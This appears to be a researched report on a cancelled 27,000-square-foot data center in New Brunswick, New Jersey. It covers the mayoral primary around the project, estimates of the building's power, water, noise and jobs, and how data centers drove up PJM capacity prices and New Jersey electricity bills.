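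The two candidates disagreed more about data centers in general than about the one on Jersey Avenue. Cahill told AFP that the factors to consider were energy consumption, environmental impact, the amount of land and the benefit to local residents, which implies judging each proposal separately. Kratovil wanted a statewide moratorium. Dziobek, whose group later campaigned for town bans, also wanted a pause, with feasibility studies of the local effects. Cahill's administration could remove the local grievance by dropping one building, without accepting Kratovil's policy. A mayor might well do that out of worry about a primary, or just because 27,000 square feet of servers did not seem worth the trouble.

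Cahill may not have been very worried. The mayor had already beaten Kratovil twice, by 54 percentage points in 2018 and 43 in 2022. Kratovil also may not have entered the race by 18 February. Food & Water Watch identified Kratovil only as an organiser in a statement two days later, although an advocacy group might leave out a candidacy on purpose. AFP was describing Kratovil as a candidate by April.

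On the other hand, few people vote in a New Brunswick primary. About 2,500 voted for mayor in June, so a crowd of 300 was equal to nearly an eighth of the turnout. Many in the crowd were students or came from other towns, and some could not have voted. But politicians who know how small the June electorate is have good reason to take even a hundred angry residents seriously. Concern about the election would therefore help explain why public pressure might have worked, and the timing of the amendment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

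Cahill won the primary by 57% to 43%. Seewald (2026), in *Cahill wins Democratic primary for 10th term as New Brunswick mayor*, gives Kratovil 1,089 votes and Cahill "1,4454", which has one digit too many. Removing one leaves 1,444, 1,445, 1,454 or 4,454. The first three all match Cahill's 57%, but 4,454 would give him about 80%. It also exceeds the 2,783 ballots that the State of New Jersey (2026) reported for the city on election night across all parties (337 cast early, 1,616 on the day and 830 by mail). Cahill's lead that night was therefore between 355 and 365 votes.

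The final count must have been a little higher. The State of New Jersey's *Official 2026 Primary Election* (2026), dated 12 June, shows that Middlesex County added 2,719 mail ballots and 2,086 others, probably provisional ballots, after election night, raising the county's total by about 6%. A similar rise in New Brunswick would be around 165 ballots, which could not have changed the winner. The state's reports count ballots, not votes for each candidate, so they don't give Cahill's certified total.

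No Republican filed for the November general election, and Kamala Harris had carried the city by 67 points in 2024. Cahill was therefore the overwhelming favourite, though the election had not yet taken place when this report was written in June.

Cahill beat Kratovil 77–23 in 2018 and 57–43 in 2026, but the two elections were too different to attribute the 20-point drop to the data center. Seewald describes the 2018 contest as a primary, but Biryukov, writing the morning after it, reported a November general election in which Kratovil ran as an independent. Cahill received 4,995 votes then and Kratovil 1,480. Kratovil's share nearly doubled in the June 2026 primary, although Kratovil received almost 400 fewer votes and Cahill about 3,500 fewer. A general election brings out many people who vote for their party's candidate without much interest in city politics. Most of them stay home for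 a June primary, which gives a committed challenger a better chance whatever the issue.

Cahill's share was also falling before anyone had mentioned a data center. It went from 77% in 2018 to 66% in 2022, when there were three candidates, and then to 57%. These were again different kinds of elections, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the decline suggests that some voters had other reasons to want a new mayor after Cahill's more than three decades in office.

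The council results also suggest that voters were judging the incumbents on more than the data center. Rebecca Escobar received 1,525 votes, Petra Gaskins 1,289 and Matt Ferguson 1,189, only 88 more than a challenger, Yori Mendez-Romero. The council's votes on the data center were unanimous, so the three incumbents presumably had the same record on it, yet 336 votes separated Escobar from Ferguson.

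It is unclear even whether the data center helped Kratovil or Cahill in the mayor's race. It gave Kratovil publicity and a victory he could cite, but it also let Cahill enter the primary as the mayor whose administration had asked for the data center's removal. A survey asking New Brunswick voters about their reasons might have separated these effects, but none seems to exist.

Six weeks after the primary, Charles Craddock, the resident who had presented the congressman's letter, asked whether the council would consider a citywide ban. According to GatherGov, Castañeda answered that the council would consider all options and was waiting for the state to decide who should be responsible for data centers' electricity use.

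## What a 27,000-square-foot data center would have used and given

The Jersey Avenue data center had no published electrical load, so the figures here are estimates based on other data centers. It would have drawn about 3 megawatts (MW, millions of watts) at ordinary density, or about 14 MW if it were packed with AI chips. At 3 MW, it would have used as much electricity as roughly 1,600 homes, but less water than the apartments the council approved for the same site. Its noise could have been a real problem for the neighbours, and it would have brought perhaps ten permanent jobs.

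### Electricity

The calculation is one multiplication:

power = floor area × watts per square foot

The data center would have had 27,000 square feet of floor space. Nearly all the uncertainty about its power use comes from its power density, or watts per square foot, which would have depended on what the operator installed.

Vineland's AI data center is the obvious comparison. The Gleaner reports 300 MW and 2.4 million square feet, while the Pinelands Alliance says the planning board first approved 2,647,628 square feet. Those figures work out to 113 to 125 watts per square foot. A 27,000-square-foot data center in New Brunswick would have drawn a little over 3 MW at that density.

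Those floor areas seem to be out of date, though some newspapers still print them. According to WHYY's *Vineland residents are protesting AI data center as concerns mount over noise*, the latest plan has less than 718,000 square feet for 350 MW, about four times the density. The first finished building seems to be just as dense. Epoch AI's *Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey* (2026) estimates its power at 70 MW, including 50 MW for the computers, based partly on satellite images of the cooling equipment. Cleanview, a website that tracks such projects, lists Vineland's first phase at 130,000 square feet and 100 MW. Epoch AI's lower power figure is safer because Epoch AI explains how it reached it. Calculating the density from Epoch AI's power figure and Cleanview's floor area assumes that both describe the same building.

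Smaller data centers closer to New Brunswick have less power per square foot. In Bridgewater, in the next county, 365 Data Centers advertises a 25,600-square-foot data center with 2.3 MW of power. Data Center Map's *365 Data Centers* lists that area as server space inside a 40,000-square-foot building. The distinction matters because nobody has said whether New Brunswick's 27,000 square feet meant the server rooms or the whole building. In neighbouring Piscataway, a building with 135,000 square feet of server space has 26 MW, according to Baxtel's directory page *Princeton Nurseries Data Center*.

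| Comparison | Floor area (sq ft) | Power (MW) | Watts per sq ft | Scaled to 27,000 sq ft (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridgewater, whole building | 40,000 | 2.3 | 58 | 1.6 |
| Bridgewater, server space | 25,600 | 2.3 | 90 | 2.4 |
| Vineland, area first approved | 2,647,628 | 300 | 113 | 3.1 |
| Vineland, area in The Gleaner | 2,400,000 | 300 | 125 | 3.4 |
| Piscataway, server space | 135,000 | 26 | 193 | 5.2 |
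| Vineland, latest plan | 718,000 | 350 | 487 | 13 |
| Vineland, first building | 130,000 | 70 | 538 | 15 |

The lower figures are more likely, mainly because of cost. Epoch AI puts Vineland's first building at $1.9 billion, chips included, or $38 million per megawatt of computing. A New Brunswick building of the same density would have held about 10 MW of computing and cost nearly $400 million. The developer in 2022 had promised to spend $170 million on the entire Jersey Avenue site. A tenant might have paid for the chips, but such a building would still have dominated the project, and the city's planning director called the data center "not critical" to it.

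Power demand might have grown beyond the smaller figure. 365 Data Centers says its Bridgewater site can expand from 2.3 MW to 20 MW, and an operator on Jersey Avenue could also have started small and asked PSE&G for more power later.

To turn power into yearly electricity use, one has to know how hard the building runs. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimate that data centers use around 50% of the capacity of their grid connections on average, because they need spare capacity for faults and maintenance. The study warns that this figure is poorly documented. Bridgewater's cooling plant is consistent with it: the plant's 300 tons of capacity can remove only a little over 1 MW of heat, so the servers there can't be drawing anything like 2.3 MW all day. For New Brunswick, the sum is

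3 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.5 = about 13,100 megawatt-hours a year

or 13.1 million kilowatt-hours (kWh). If an average New Jersey home uses 8,000 kWh a year, which is a round assumption, that is about 1,600 homes. The 14 MW version would have used as much as 7,700 homes. A building that trained AI models might have used more than either figure, since Smith and colleagues assume that training servers work at 80% of their capability, against 20% by 2030 for servers that answer users' requests.

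New Brunswick has around 17,000 homes, based on the city's count of affordable units. The data center alone would have used as much electricity as a tenth of those homes, or nearly half in the dense version, so residents were right to call it a heavy user of electricity.

Their predictions are harder to defend for a data center this small. PSE&G charges households the same rates across its territory, so people near Jersey Avenue would not have paid more than people in other PSE&G towns, and 3 MW is far too little to double everyone's bill. Rolling blackouts were also unlikely. PJM's *SRRTEP Committee* (2025), a planning document from the regional grid operator, describes a developer's request for a new 69,000-volt connection for a 60 MW data center in Kenilworth, New Jersey. The New Brunswick data center would have needed a twentieth of that power. It would take a hundred buildings like this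 one to match Vineland, so its share of any cumulative burden would have been small.

### How the cooling would have used water

A data center's cooling system moves heat from the servers outdoors. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026), a review from the University of California, Santa Barbara, divides the usual system into three loops. In the first loop, air or liquid picks up heat from the racks and passes it to chilled water in the second. The third loop carries the heat outside. Data centers differ in water use mostly because of the equipment that releases the heat outdoors.

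An evaporative system commonly uses a cooling tower, which sprays warm water into a stream of air. Some of the water evaporates and carries away heat, and the operator has to replace that water. The operator must also drain some of the remaining water regularly, because evaporation leaves minerals behind. A dry cooler works more like a car radiator, with fans that push outdoor air over pipes of hot liquid, and nothing evaporates. Some dry coolers also spray a mist into the air on hot days.

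Developers often promise a "closed-loop" system, in which the same liquid circulates inside the pipes. Such a system can still use a lot of water, because the operator may spray water over the outside of the pipes to cool them. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) describes a Meta campus in Indiana that has closed-loop liquid cooling and will still need 8 million gallons a day when complete. By the rule of thumb that Masanet cites, filling the pipes of a 3 MW building would take 3,000 to 10,000 gallons, once, which is at most a fifth of what an average American home uses indoors in a year.

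Operators have chosen evaporative cooling because it saves electricity. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* puts the saving at 25–35% of the power needed for cooling at the summer peak. That advantage may be shrinking. Uptime Institute's *Dry cooling energy performance can rival evaporative cooling* (2026) compared working data centers in several climates and found that good design and operation mattered more than the type of system. New AI equipment can also run hotter, which makes dry cooling easier. Masanet calculates that if the liquid reaching the chips can be as warm as 45 °C, a dry cooler can work without a chiller until the outdoor air reaches 40 °C (104 °F), which is rare in New Jersey. An AI data center on Jersey Avenue might therefore have used less water per kilowatt-hour than an ordinary one, though much more electricity.

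### The water estimate

Engineers measure cooling water in litres per kilowatt-hour of electricity used by the computers. If the New Brunswick building had the same overhead for cooling and other equipment that Epoch AI assumes for Vineland, about 9.4 million of its 13.1 million kWh would have gone to the computers. Then

water per year = computing electricity × litres per kWh

*AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* gives water use of 0.09 to 1.80 litres per kWh for hyperscale data centers (very large ones, typically 100 MW or more) and 1.99 to 4.00 for traditional evaporative systems, across 15 American climate zones. Vineland's developers give a lower figure per kWh. WHYY reported that an engineer testified the 300 MW site would need about 8 million gallons a year, with more than 400 fans and a misting spray on the hottest days.

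| Cooling | Litres per kWh | Gallons a day at 3 MW | Gallons a day at 14 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fans with some misting (Vineland's estimate) | 0.03 | 220 | 1,000 |
| Hyperscale, lowest | 0.09 | 600 | 2,900 |
| Hyperscale, highest | 1.80 | 12,200 | 57,000 |
| Traditional evaporative, lowest | 1.99 | 13,500 | 63,000 |
| Traditional evaporative, highest | 4.00 | 27,200 | 127,000 |

Vineland's estimate is somewhat doubtful because it is only a third of the lowest published figure and the project's numbers have changed. An early report gave 1.1 million gallons a year, DataOne's chief executive later said up to 20 million, and Nebius now gives about seven Olympic swimming pools, or roughly 4.6 million. But a low figure is believable because Epoch AI identifies the cooling equipment in its satellite images as air-cooled chillers, which don't evaporate water. Even 20 million gallons a year would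 scale down to about 550 gallons a day for New Brunswick, the indoor use of four homes.

Masanet puts indoor water use in an average American home at 138 gallons a day. At that rate, the 660 apartments would use about 91,000 gallons a day. Apartments probably use less than the average home, but even a 3 MW data center with the most water-intensive cooling would have needed less than a third as much. To use more water than the apartments, the data center would have needed a capacity of about 14 MW and old-fashioned cooling towers, which are an odd way to cool new AI chips. Dziobek's remark that the water use would be "off the charts" does not fit a building of this size.

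Evaporative cooling systems use the most water on hot days, when households also use more, so averages can hide a problem. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a study of public water systems, reports that a large data center with evaporative cooling can often need more than a million gallons on a peak summer day. If water use in New Brunswick's worst 3 MW case had tripled on such a day, the data center would have needed about 80,000 gallons, still less than the apartments' daily average.

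Reports on Vineland often include a much larger figure, up to 5 million gallons of drinking water a day for hyperscale data centers. Even at 4 litres per kWh, a data center would need about 200 MW of computers running continuously to use that much. The Pacific Institute (2026), a water research organisation, found that withdrawals by individual data centers range from 270 gallons to 3.9 million gallons a day. Because the range is so wide, a water figure for "a data center" is of little use without the building's power and type of cooling.

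The Pacific Institute adds that data centers usually use much more water indirectly, mostly at the power plants that supply their electricity, than they do on site. That would have been true of the New Brunswick data center if it had used dry cooling. But the indirect water would have come from wherever the power plants were, not from the city's supply.

### Noise at the nearest homes and the school

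The objection about noise applies to a small data center more than most of the others residents raised in February. Cooling fans run day and night, and dry cooling, which saves water, tends to need more of them.

New Jersey's *Noise Control* code (2026) limits continuous sound from a business, measured at the property line of a home, to 65 decibels by day and 50 between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. At a school the limit is 65 at any hour. These limits use a scale that gives less weight to low-pitched sound, which people hear less well, so the code also sets a separate limit for each band of frequencies. A low hum can exceed one of these even if it meets the overall limit. The penalty is up to $3,000 a day for each offence.

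ANJEC (2026), in a leaflet for local campaigners, warns that noise from fans and backup generators often exceeds 80–90 decibels. It doesn't give the distance from the equipment, so the figure can't be used to work out how loud the noise would be for a neighbour. In the open, sound from a compact source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. Equipment that measures 70 decibels at 25 feet would be down to 50 at 250 feet, while equipment that measures 85 at 25 feet would take about 1,400 feet to drop to the same level.

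The Jersey Avenue site doesn't have room for that much distance. If its 22 acres were a square, each side would be about 980 feet long, and there are homes on one side and a middle school next door. The new apartments would have been even closer. No published drawing shows where on the site the data center would have stood, so its distance from the homes, school or apartments is unknown.

The data center in Vineland is a rough test case for noise. Two residents who live within a mile of it, one about half a mile away, have sued DataOne over a constant hum, according to Government Technology's *New Jersey Neighbors Sue Over Humming Noise From Data Center*. They say in the lawsuit that county inspectors issued a violation notice in March 2026 for noise above 50 decibels at night. The developers blamed temporary construction noise.

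Sound energy increases with the amount of equipment and falls with the square of the distance. Vineland was then running at about 70 MW, so a 3 MW building with similar equipment would have been as loud at 550 feet as Vineland was at half a mile. This probably overstates the problem, because Vineland was also running generators around the clock. Operators can also reduce the noise, and Nebius says it keeps its chillers indoors for that reason. Still, some homes would very likely have been within 550 feet, and neighbours had good grounds to ask for a noise study before the council allowed the use.

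### Backup generators

A data center keeps diesel generators in case the grid fails. Batteries power the servers for the short time before the generators start. Bridgewater's 13,000-gallon tank holds enough fuel to run its generators for 72 hours, so at full load they burn about 180 gallons an hour. New Brunswick's building would probably have needed something similar, a few hundred feet from a school.

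Diesel exhaust contains soot and nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. The speakers' warnings about pollution and health problems therefore had a basis, but backup engines run only during outages and regular tests. The operator could have scheduled the tests for when the school was empty. The tests would have had to meet the ordinary noise limits, because the rules exempt emergency generators only while the power is out.

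Vineland's generators did far more damage because they supplied everyday power. According to a news summary on Baxtel, the site ran 62 gas generators without permits for nearly a year and released an estimated 140 tons of nitrogen oxides, and the state fined DataOne $1.07 million. DataOne has since turned to fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. Floodlight's *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law'* describes the company as the first in New Jersey to seek its own power plant for a data center. Nothing suggests that anyone planned a power plant for Jersey Avenue, where the city expected PSE&G to supply the electricity.

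### Jobs, revenue and the park

Nebius expects about 200 permanent jobs and 1,000 construction jobs at Vineland. Scaling those figures by power gives New Brunswick ten construction jobs and two permanent ones, but the permanent figure is too low because even a small data center needs a minimum staff. Bridgewater has a guard and a technician on site at all hours, according to Data Center Map, and filling one post around the clock takes four or five full-time employees. With a manager, that makes about ten people. Guillebeaux, the resident who would have accepted the building if it brought thousands of jobs, was right to expect only a few. With only about 200 permanent jobs expected at Vineland, no data center in New Jersey seems likely to have met his condition.

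The construction work would have been a small addition to a project with at least 600 apartments, which will need builders anyway.

Revenue is harder to estimate because nobody has published what the data center would have paid. If the 2022 tax exemption covered it, the city would probably have received a negotiated annual charge instead of ordinary property tax. Some towns also negotiate payments for local projects. NJEDA's *Comprehensive Plan on Data Centers*, the state economic development agency's guide for towns, cites Cedar Rapids, Iowa, where Google pays roughly $350,000 to $400,000 a year for each building. Google builds on a far larger scale, though, and Cedar Rapids gave up about 70% of the property tax for 20 years to get the investment. A 3 MW building could hardly have brought in as much, and no one has reported that New Brunswick was negotiating such a payment.

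The four-acre park will bring the city no rent and employ almost nobody, but it will be valuable to the people who use it. Several residents told the council that their part of the city has very few parks, Jersey Digs reported. At least 600 new households will make the shortage worse if the apartments are built without a park. Although the site had room for both the park and the data center, people living near Jersey Avenue benefited from the exchange. They gave up about ten jobs, most of which might have gone to other people, and a share of an unknown payment to the city, but they avoided a source of noise at night.

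## Whether data centers raised New Jersey's electricity bills

By the state's figures, electricity bills in New Jersey rose roughly 17 to 20% in 2025, and data centers were probably the largest single cause. They raised bills mainly through the capacity market, an auction in which PJM pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. PJM runs the grid and wholesale market for New Jersey, twelve other states and Washington, D.C., and most of the data centers behind the increase are in the other states. The cancelled data center on Jersey Avenue would have added at most cents a year to a household's bill.

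AFP reported in the Manchester Times that the average household's energy costs rose by nearly 17%, and it named data centers as a contributor without estimating their share. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a study by the state's utility regulator, the Board of Public Utilities, gives a range of 17 to 20%. That range comes from an announcement the board made in February 2025, before the new rates began in June, so it was a forecast. What households paid also depended on how much electricity they used.

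### What a household pays for

An electricity bill has four main parts. Energy is the electricity itself. Capacity is a payment to power plants for being ready in the hours of highest demand, whether or not they run. Transmission covers the high-voltage lines that carry power across the region, and distribution covers the local substations, poles and wires.

A 1999 state law opened electricity sales to competition, so PSE&G and New Jersey's other utilities deliver power but buy it from other companies. Households can choose their own supplier. For those that don't, the state oversees a yearly auction for what it calls Basic Generation Service. The winning companies commit to supply a utility's customers for three years, buy energy and capacity through PJM, and recover the cost from those customers.

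According to Lahvis and colleagues, these contracts protect households against swings in the price of energy but generally not against a lasting rise in the price of capacity. While the region had more power plants than it needed, New Jersey customers benefited from the low market price without paying for long-term protection. But when the price of capacity jumped, they were exposed to the increase.

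The state had tried to get that protection in 2011, when the legislature ordered the utilities to sign 15-year contracts for 2,000 MW of new power plants. Owners of existing plants sued, and federal courts struck the law down because only the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) may set wholesale capacity prices. New Jersey's suppliers still buy all or nearly all their capacity in PJM's auctions.

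PJM (2026) points out that capacity made up only 6.5% of the cost of wholesale power in 2024 and 15.8% in 2025, and that wholesale power is only part of a household bill. But even a small part of a bill can raise the total a lot if its price increases fivefold.

### How PJM sets the price of capacity

PJM first forecasts peak demand for a "delivery year", which runs from June to May. It then adds a reserve, currently 20%, for breakdowns and unexpected demand. The reserve is meant to limit power shortages to one day in ten years. Most data center demand enters the forecast through adjustments that utilities submit for large customers in their areas.

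Power plant owners then offer the lowest price at which they will promise to have each plant available. PJM requires most plants to take part so that owners can't create a shortage by withholding supply. It credits a plant only with the power it expects to get from it when the grid is under strain. For 2027/28, for example, PJM counted 70% of the rated power of a battery that can run for eight hours.

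PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and works upward until supply meets a demand curve. Every accepted plant gets the price at that point, even if it offered to take far less. The curve sets its highest price when supply is 99% of what PJM needs, half that price at 101.5%, and zero at 106%. The newest auction had a requirement of 156,013 MW, so a supply increase of about 3,900 MW would be enough to move from the highest price to half of it. That is equivalent to the demand of about eleven data centers the size of Vineland's latest plan.

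Since the 2026/27 auction, capacity prices have also had a temporary cap of about $325 per megawatt-day (one megawatt of capacity kept available for one day) and a floor of about $175. Both came from a settlement after Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro complained to FERC about high prices. In April 2026, FERC extended them for two more auctions.

The prices below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) and, for New Jersey, from Lahvis and colleagues.

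| Delivery year | Price across PJM ($ per MW-day) | Price in New Jersey ($ per MW-day) | Total charges ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | 28.92 | 53.60 | 2.2 |
| 2025/26 | 269.92 | 269.92 | 14.7 |
| 2026/27 | 329.17 | 329.17 | 16.1 |
| 2027/28 | 333.44 | 333.44 | 16.4 |
| 2028/29 | 325.00 | 325.00 | 16.4 |

The often-quoted ninefold jump in capacity prices for 2025/26 is the PJM-wide figure. New Jersey's price rose fivefold because it was already higher than in most of the region. In earlier auctions, transmission lines into the state could not carry enough cheap power from elsewhere at peak times, so PJM had to pay extra for nearby plants. In the later auctions, the whole region was short of capacity and everyone paid the same price.

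The last three auctions all ended at the price cap. In the last two, PJM bought less than it needed, by about 6,500 MW and then 6,800 MW. PJM will therefore have a smaller reserve, though blackouts aren't certain. The next auction, for 2029/30, is due on 9 December 2026.

### What the jump cost one household

A household's yearly capacity cost is roughly

share of peak demand (MW) × price per MW-day × 365

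Suppose a household's share of the peak is 2.5 kilowatts, or 0.0025 MW, which is about what a home with air conditioning might use on a hot afternoon.

- 2024/25: 0.0025 × $53.60 × 365 = $49
- 2025/26: 0.0025 × $269.92 × 365 = $246

The increase is $197 a year, or about $16 a month. At the 2028/29 price the household would pay $297.

If the household uses 8,000 kilowatt-hours a year and paid 18 cents for each before the jump, both round assumptions, its old annual bill was $1,440, and the extra $197 would raise it by 14%. The rise would be 11% with a peak share of 2 kilowatts and 16% with 3 kilowatts. Capacity could therefore explain most of the 17 to 20% increase. The rest would have to come from energy, power lines or the margins that suppliers add for risk.

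### The Market Monitor's estimates

PJM's Independent Market Monitor, a company called Monitoring Analytics, checks whether anyone is abusing market power. For each auction since the jump, it has estimated how much data centers added to the cost by recalculating the result without data center demand in the forecast and comparing that with the actual result.

Data centers added $9.33 billion to the cost of PJM's capacity auction for 2025/26, according to S&P Global (2026). They added $6.3 billion in the newest auction, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). For the two auctions in between, Lahvis and colleagues report that data centers raised the cost by 82.1% in 2026/27 and 65.5% in 2027/28.

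| Delivery year | Total charges ($ billion) | Due to data centers ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 14.7 | 9.3 | 64% |
| 2026/27 | 16.1 | 7.3 | 45% |
| 2027/28 | 16.4 | 6.5 | 40% |
| 2028/29 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 38% |

The four estimates add up to $29.4 billion, which is the total that Joseph Bowring, the Monitor's president, gave to Utility Dive.

The price limits explain most of the apparent yearly decline in data centers' effect on cost. The cap lowers the actual cost, and the floor probably raises the cost in the scenario without data centers. In 2026/27 the price in that scenario works out to about $182 per megawatt-day, close to the floor. The Monitor found that without the limits, data centers would have raised the cost by 278% in 2026/27 and 283% in 2027/28, making up about 74% of the total in both years.

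These percentages are large because the demand curve is steep. In 2025/26 data centers raised the amount of capacity PJM bought by only 1.7% but raised the total cost by 174%, because every power plant in the auction received the higher price. The price for that year without data centers comes to about $110, at which the household in the example would have paid about $100 for capacity instead of $246. Data centers would then account for about three quarters of the household's $197 increase and would have raised its whole bill by about 10%.

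This estimate is approximate because the method assumes that power plants would have made the same offers without data centers. That is doubtful over several years, since lower prices would have led some owners to close plants, and prices would then have partly recovered. The estimate is a better measure of data centers' effect on a particular auction than of what a decade without them would have been like.

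The Monitor would have found much the same saving if it had removed any other demand of the same size, such as a few million air conditioners. But the air conditioners were already there when capacity was cheap, and most of the change since then came from data centers. PJM expected peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts (32,000 MW) between 2024 and 2030, and it attributes about 30 of those gigawatts to data centers.

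Some of that demand may never arrive, because the Monitor's figures include data centers that exist only in forecasts. PJM normally buys capacity for them three years ahead, and customers can end up paying for it during the delivery year even if the data centers have not been built. Lahvis and colleagues compare the forecasts of large new loads for summer 2025 with what happened. Demand was 14% above the forecast in one zone, 12% above in the zone around Virginia's data centers, and 12% below in PSE&G's zone. In three zones, the expected new load did not appear at all. Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*, reported that state consumer advocates and the Monitor wanted PJM to postpone the December auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast. PJM replied that the auction should go ahead, citing the price cap and the disruption a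 delay would cause, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026).

PJM also warns that total charges overstate what customers pay, because some suppliers don't depend on the auction price: they own power plants or have private contracts. This matters much less in New Jersey than in other states, because New Jersey's suppliers buy nearly everything at auction.

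Bowring wants data centers to arrange their own power supply or buy it in a separate auction, and a high estimate helps his case. But the state regulator's staff also call data centers the primary driver of the shortage, and PJM blames it on a surge in data center demand combined with supply chain problems. Bowring believes data centers have also raised energy and transmission costs, so the full effect on bills may be larger than the capacity figures.

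### What else raised the price

Even without data centers, the 2025/26 price would have been about $110, twice what New Jersey had paid the year before, so data centers were not the only cause of the increase.

One cause was the stricter rules PJM adopted for how much capacity each type of power plant could claim, after many gas plants failed to run during a winter storm in December 2022. The rules first applied to the 2025/26 auction and reduced the capacity that PJM could buy. Critics called the rating method a "black box", and the president of New Jersey's utility board asked PJM whether it was still right to rate gas plants so low in winter. A consultant that PJM hired found the method generally reasonable.

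PJM's table of eligible generation inside its territory also shows a drop of about 5,000 MW between 2024/25 and 2025/26, most likely because plants closed. Closures have continued since. In the newest auction, coal supplied about 2,900 MW less than in the previous one, mainly because plants closed or switched to gas.

High prices have attracted few new power plants. The newest auction brought in only 525 megawatts of new or expanded generation, less than a tenth of the shortfall. Gas projects took an average of 7.4 years to get from application to an agreement to connect to PJM's grid, according to a study cited by Lahvis and colleagues. Permits can add years to that, while a data center can be running in two or three years. PJM has since changed its connection process, and 811 projects totaling 220 gigawatts applied in the first round under the new rules, though many will probably never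 be built.

Gas turbines are scarce too. A 2022 estimate put the cost of a new gas plant at about $1,100 per kilowatt of capacity, and by early 2026 the cost was about $3,000. Data centers are a large part of why so many companies want turbines, so the shortage isn't entirely separate from their effect on bills.

The price increase can't be divided into a percentage for each cause, because the separate effects can add up to more than the whole increase. The American Public Power Association notes that the data center estimate for 2025/26 was the seventh set of such calculations the Monitor had made for the same auction. On a steep curve, removing any one cause can lower the price a lot. For example, the same data centers would have raised the price much less if PJM had connected new plants within three years, and the slow connections would have mattered less without the data centers.

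The price cap kept bills from rising further. Utility Dive reported the Monitor's estimate that it saved customers $3.2 billion in 2026/27, and a later article put the saving for 2027/28 at $9.9 billion. Shapiro's office claims about $18 billion for the same two years, but the Monitor's total of $13.1 billion seems safer because the governor negotiated the cap.

### When more demand lowers rates

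Growing demand can also make electricity cheaper. A utility has to pay for its wires however much power flows through them. If the wires cost $1 billion a year and customers use 10 billion kilowatt-hours, customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for them. If a data center raises sales to 11 billion kilowatt-hours and needs no new wires, the charge falls to about 9.1 cents. But if connecting the data center adds $200 million a year to the cost, the charge rises to about 10.9 cents. The data center industry's best argument depends on new data centers usually lowering the charge, as in the first example.

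A few years ago, PJM had more power plants than it needed. For 2020/21, it wanted a reserve of 15.5% and secured about 23%, at a price of $76.53 per megawatt-day. A new data center could have used existing plants and helped pay for them. For 2028/29, PJM wants a reserve of 20% but has secured only 14.7%. Because PJM is now short of its target, new demand pushes up the price for everyone.

The exception is a data center that agrees to use less power when supply is short. A 2025 study cited by Lahvis and colleagues calculated that PJM could add 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new customers gave up an average of 0.25% of their electricity over the year. In a March 2026 study, Yury Dvorkin and Abraham Silverman found that connecting new customers on interruptible terms would cost the whole system $15–16 billion a year less than guaranteeing them power at all times. The study compares two ways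 of connecting data centers, so it doesn't show that bills would be lower than with no data centers. Interruptible data centers would still use a lot of power the rest of the time, and Lahvis and colleagues expect them to raise average energy prices.

New Jersey is badly placed to benefit even when the industry's argument is right. A data center in Virginia helps pay for a Virginia utility's local wires, which saves that utility's customers money. But it also pushes up the capacity price, which is the same in New Jersey as in Virginia.

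### How much New Brunswick could have changed

PJM forecasts a summer peak of about 156,000 MW in 2026. The New Brunswick data center's estimated 3 MW would have been one part in 52,000 of that, and even the dense version, at 14 MW, about one part in 11,000. PJM now adjusts its auction forecast separately only for new customers of at least 50 MW, so it would not have separated this building from the general trend.

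The New Brunswick data center would not have changed the price at the auctions since 2026/27, because the price was already at the cap. PJM would have been 3 MW shorter of capacity. If the price had been below the cap, the data center would have raised it slightly. With the top of the demand curve at $325 and supply unchanged, 3 MW of extra demand would raise the price by about 12 cents per megawatt-day, or 11 cents a year for the household in the example.

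The residents who spoke of a cumulative burden still had a point. Adding twelve cents to the price of all the capacity that PJM buys costs about $6 million a year, while capacity for the building would cost only about $360,000. Other people pay most of what such a building adds to the region's costs, in amounts too small for any of them to notice. A few thousand megawatts of data centers are enough to make those amounts noticeable, and one council can do very little about that.

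Even a statewide moratorium on data centers would do little to lower New Jersey's electricity prices. *Nearly 100 NJ towns have banned data centers* (Hayes, 2026) quotes Silverman, an energy researcher at Johns Hopkins University, as saying that "most of the pricing impacts are actually coming from out of state". He said a statewide moratorium "really makes a difference" in New York because that state has its own grid. The forecasts support his view. New Jersey accounts for 10–12% of PJM's peak demand, and PJM expects the most growth among its western utilities, in Illinois, Ohio, Indiana and Kentucky, with Virginia's main utility also growing much faster than most. If New Jersey refused a data center and the developer built it in Pennsylvania instead, New Jersey's capacity price would be about the same.

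Silverman's point is strongest while all of PJM pays one price. If the transmission lines into New Jersey become a bottleneck again, as they were in 2024/25, demand inside the state will have a greater effect on what its residents pay, so a large local data center will affect their bills more than one in Ohio.

When a large customer needs a local grid upgrade, such as a new substation or a stronger line, its own utility builds it, and state rules largely determine whether the customer pays or the utility spreads the cost over everyone it serves. Refusing a data center in New Jersey therefore does save money in the state on these upgrades, unless the developer would have paid for them anyway. The state also has more power over these costs than over PJM's auction. *New Jersey increases transmission oversight in 'affordability' push* (Howland, 2026) describes laws signed in July that provide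 for a large-load tariff (separate rates and terms for data centers), are meant to reduce transmission owners' profits, and require state approval for some of their projects.

Who should pay is also unsettled at the regional level. PJM had planned to start a special auction for extra power supplies on 30 September, but FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about how PJM would divide the cost, and PJM postponed the auction, according to Howland's *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (2026).

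## Bans in other New Jersey towns and the lawsuits against them

New Brunswick removed data centers from the permitted uses for one site. By 2 December 2026, more than 120 of New Jersey's 564 municipalities had banned them everywhere within their borders. The movement began before the New Brunswick vote, and one county gave its towns a ready-made ban in 2025. Three developers, each with a particular site in mind, have sued, but no court seems to have ruled yet on whether a ban is valid.

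### How a town-wide ban works

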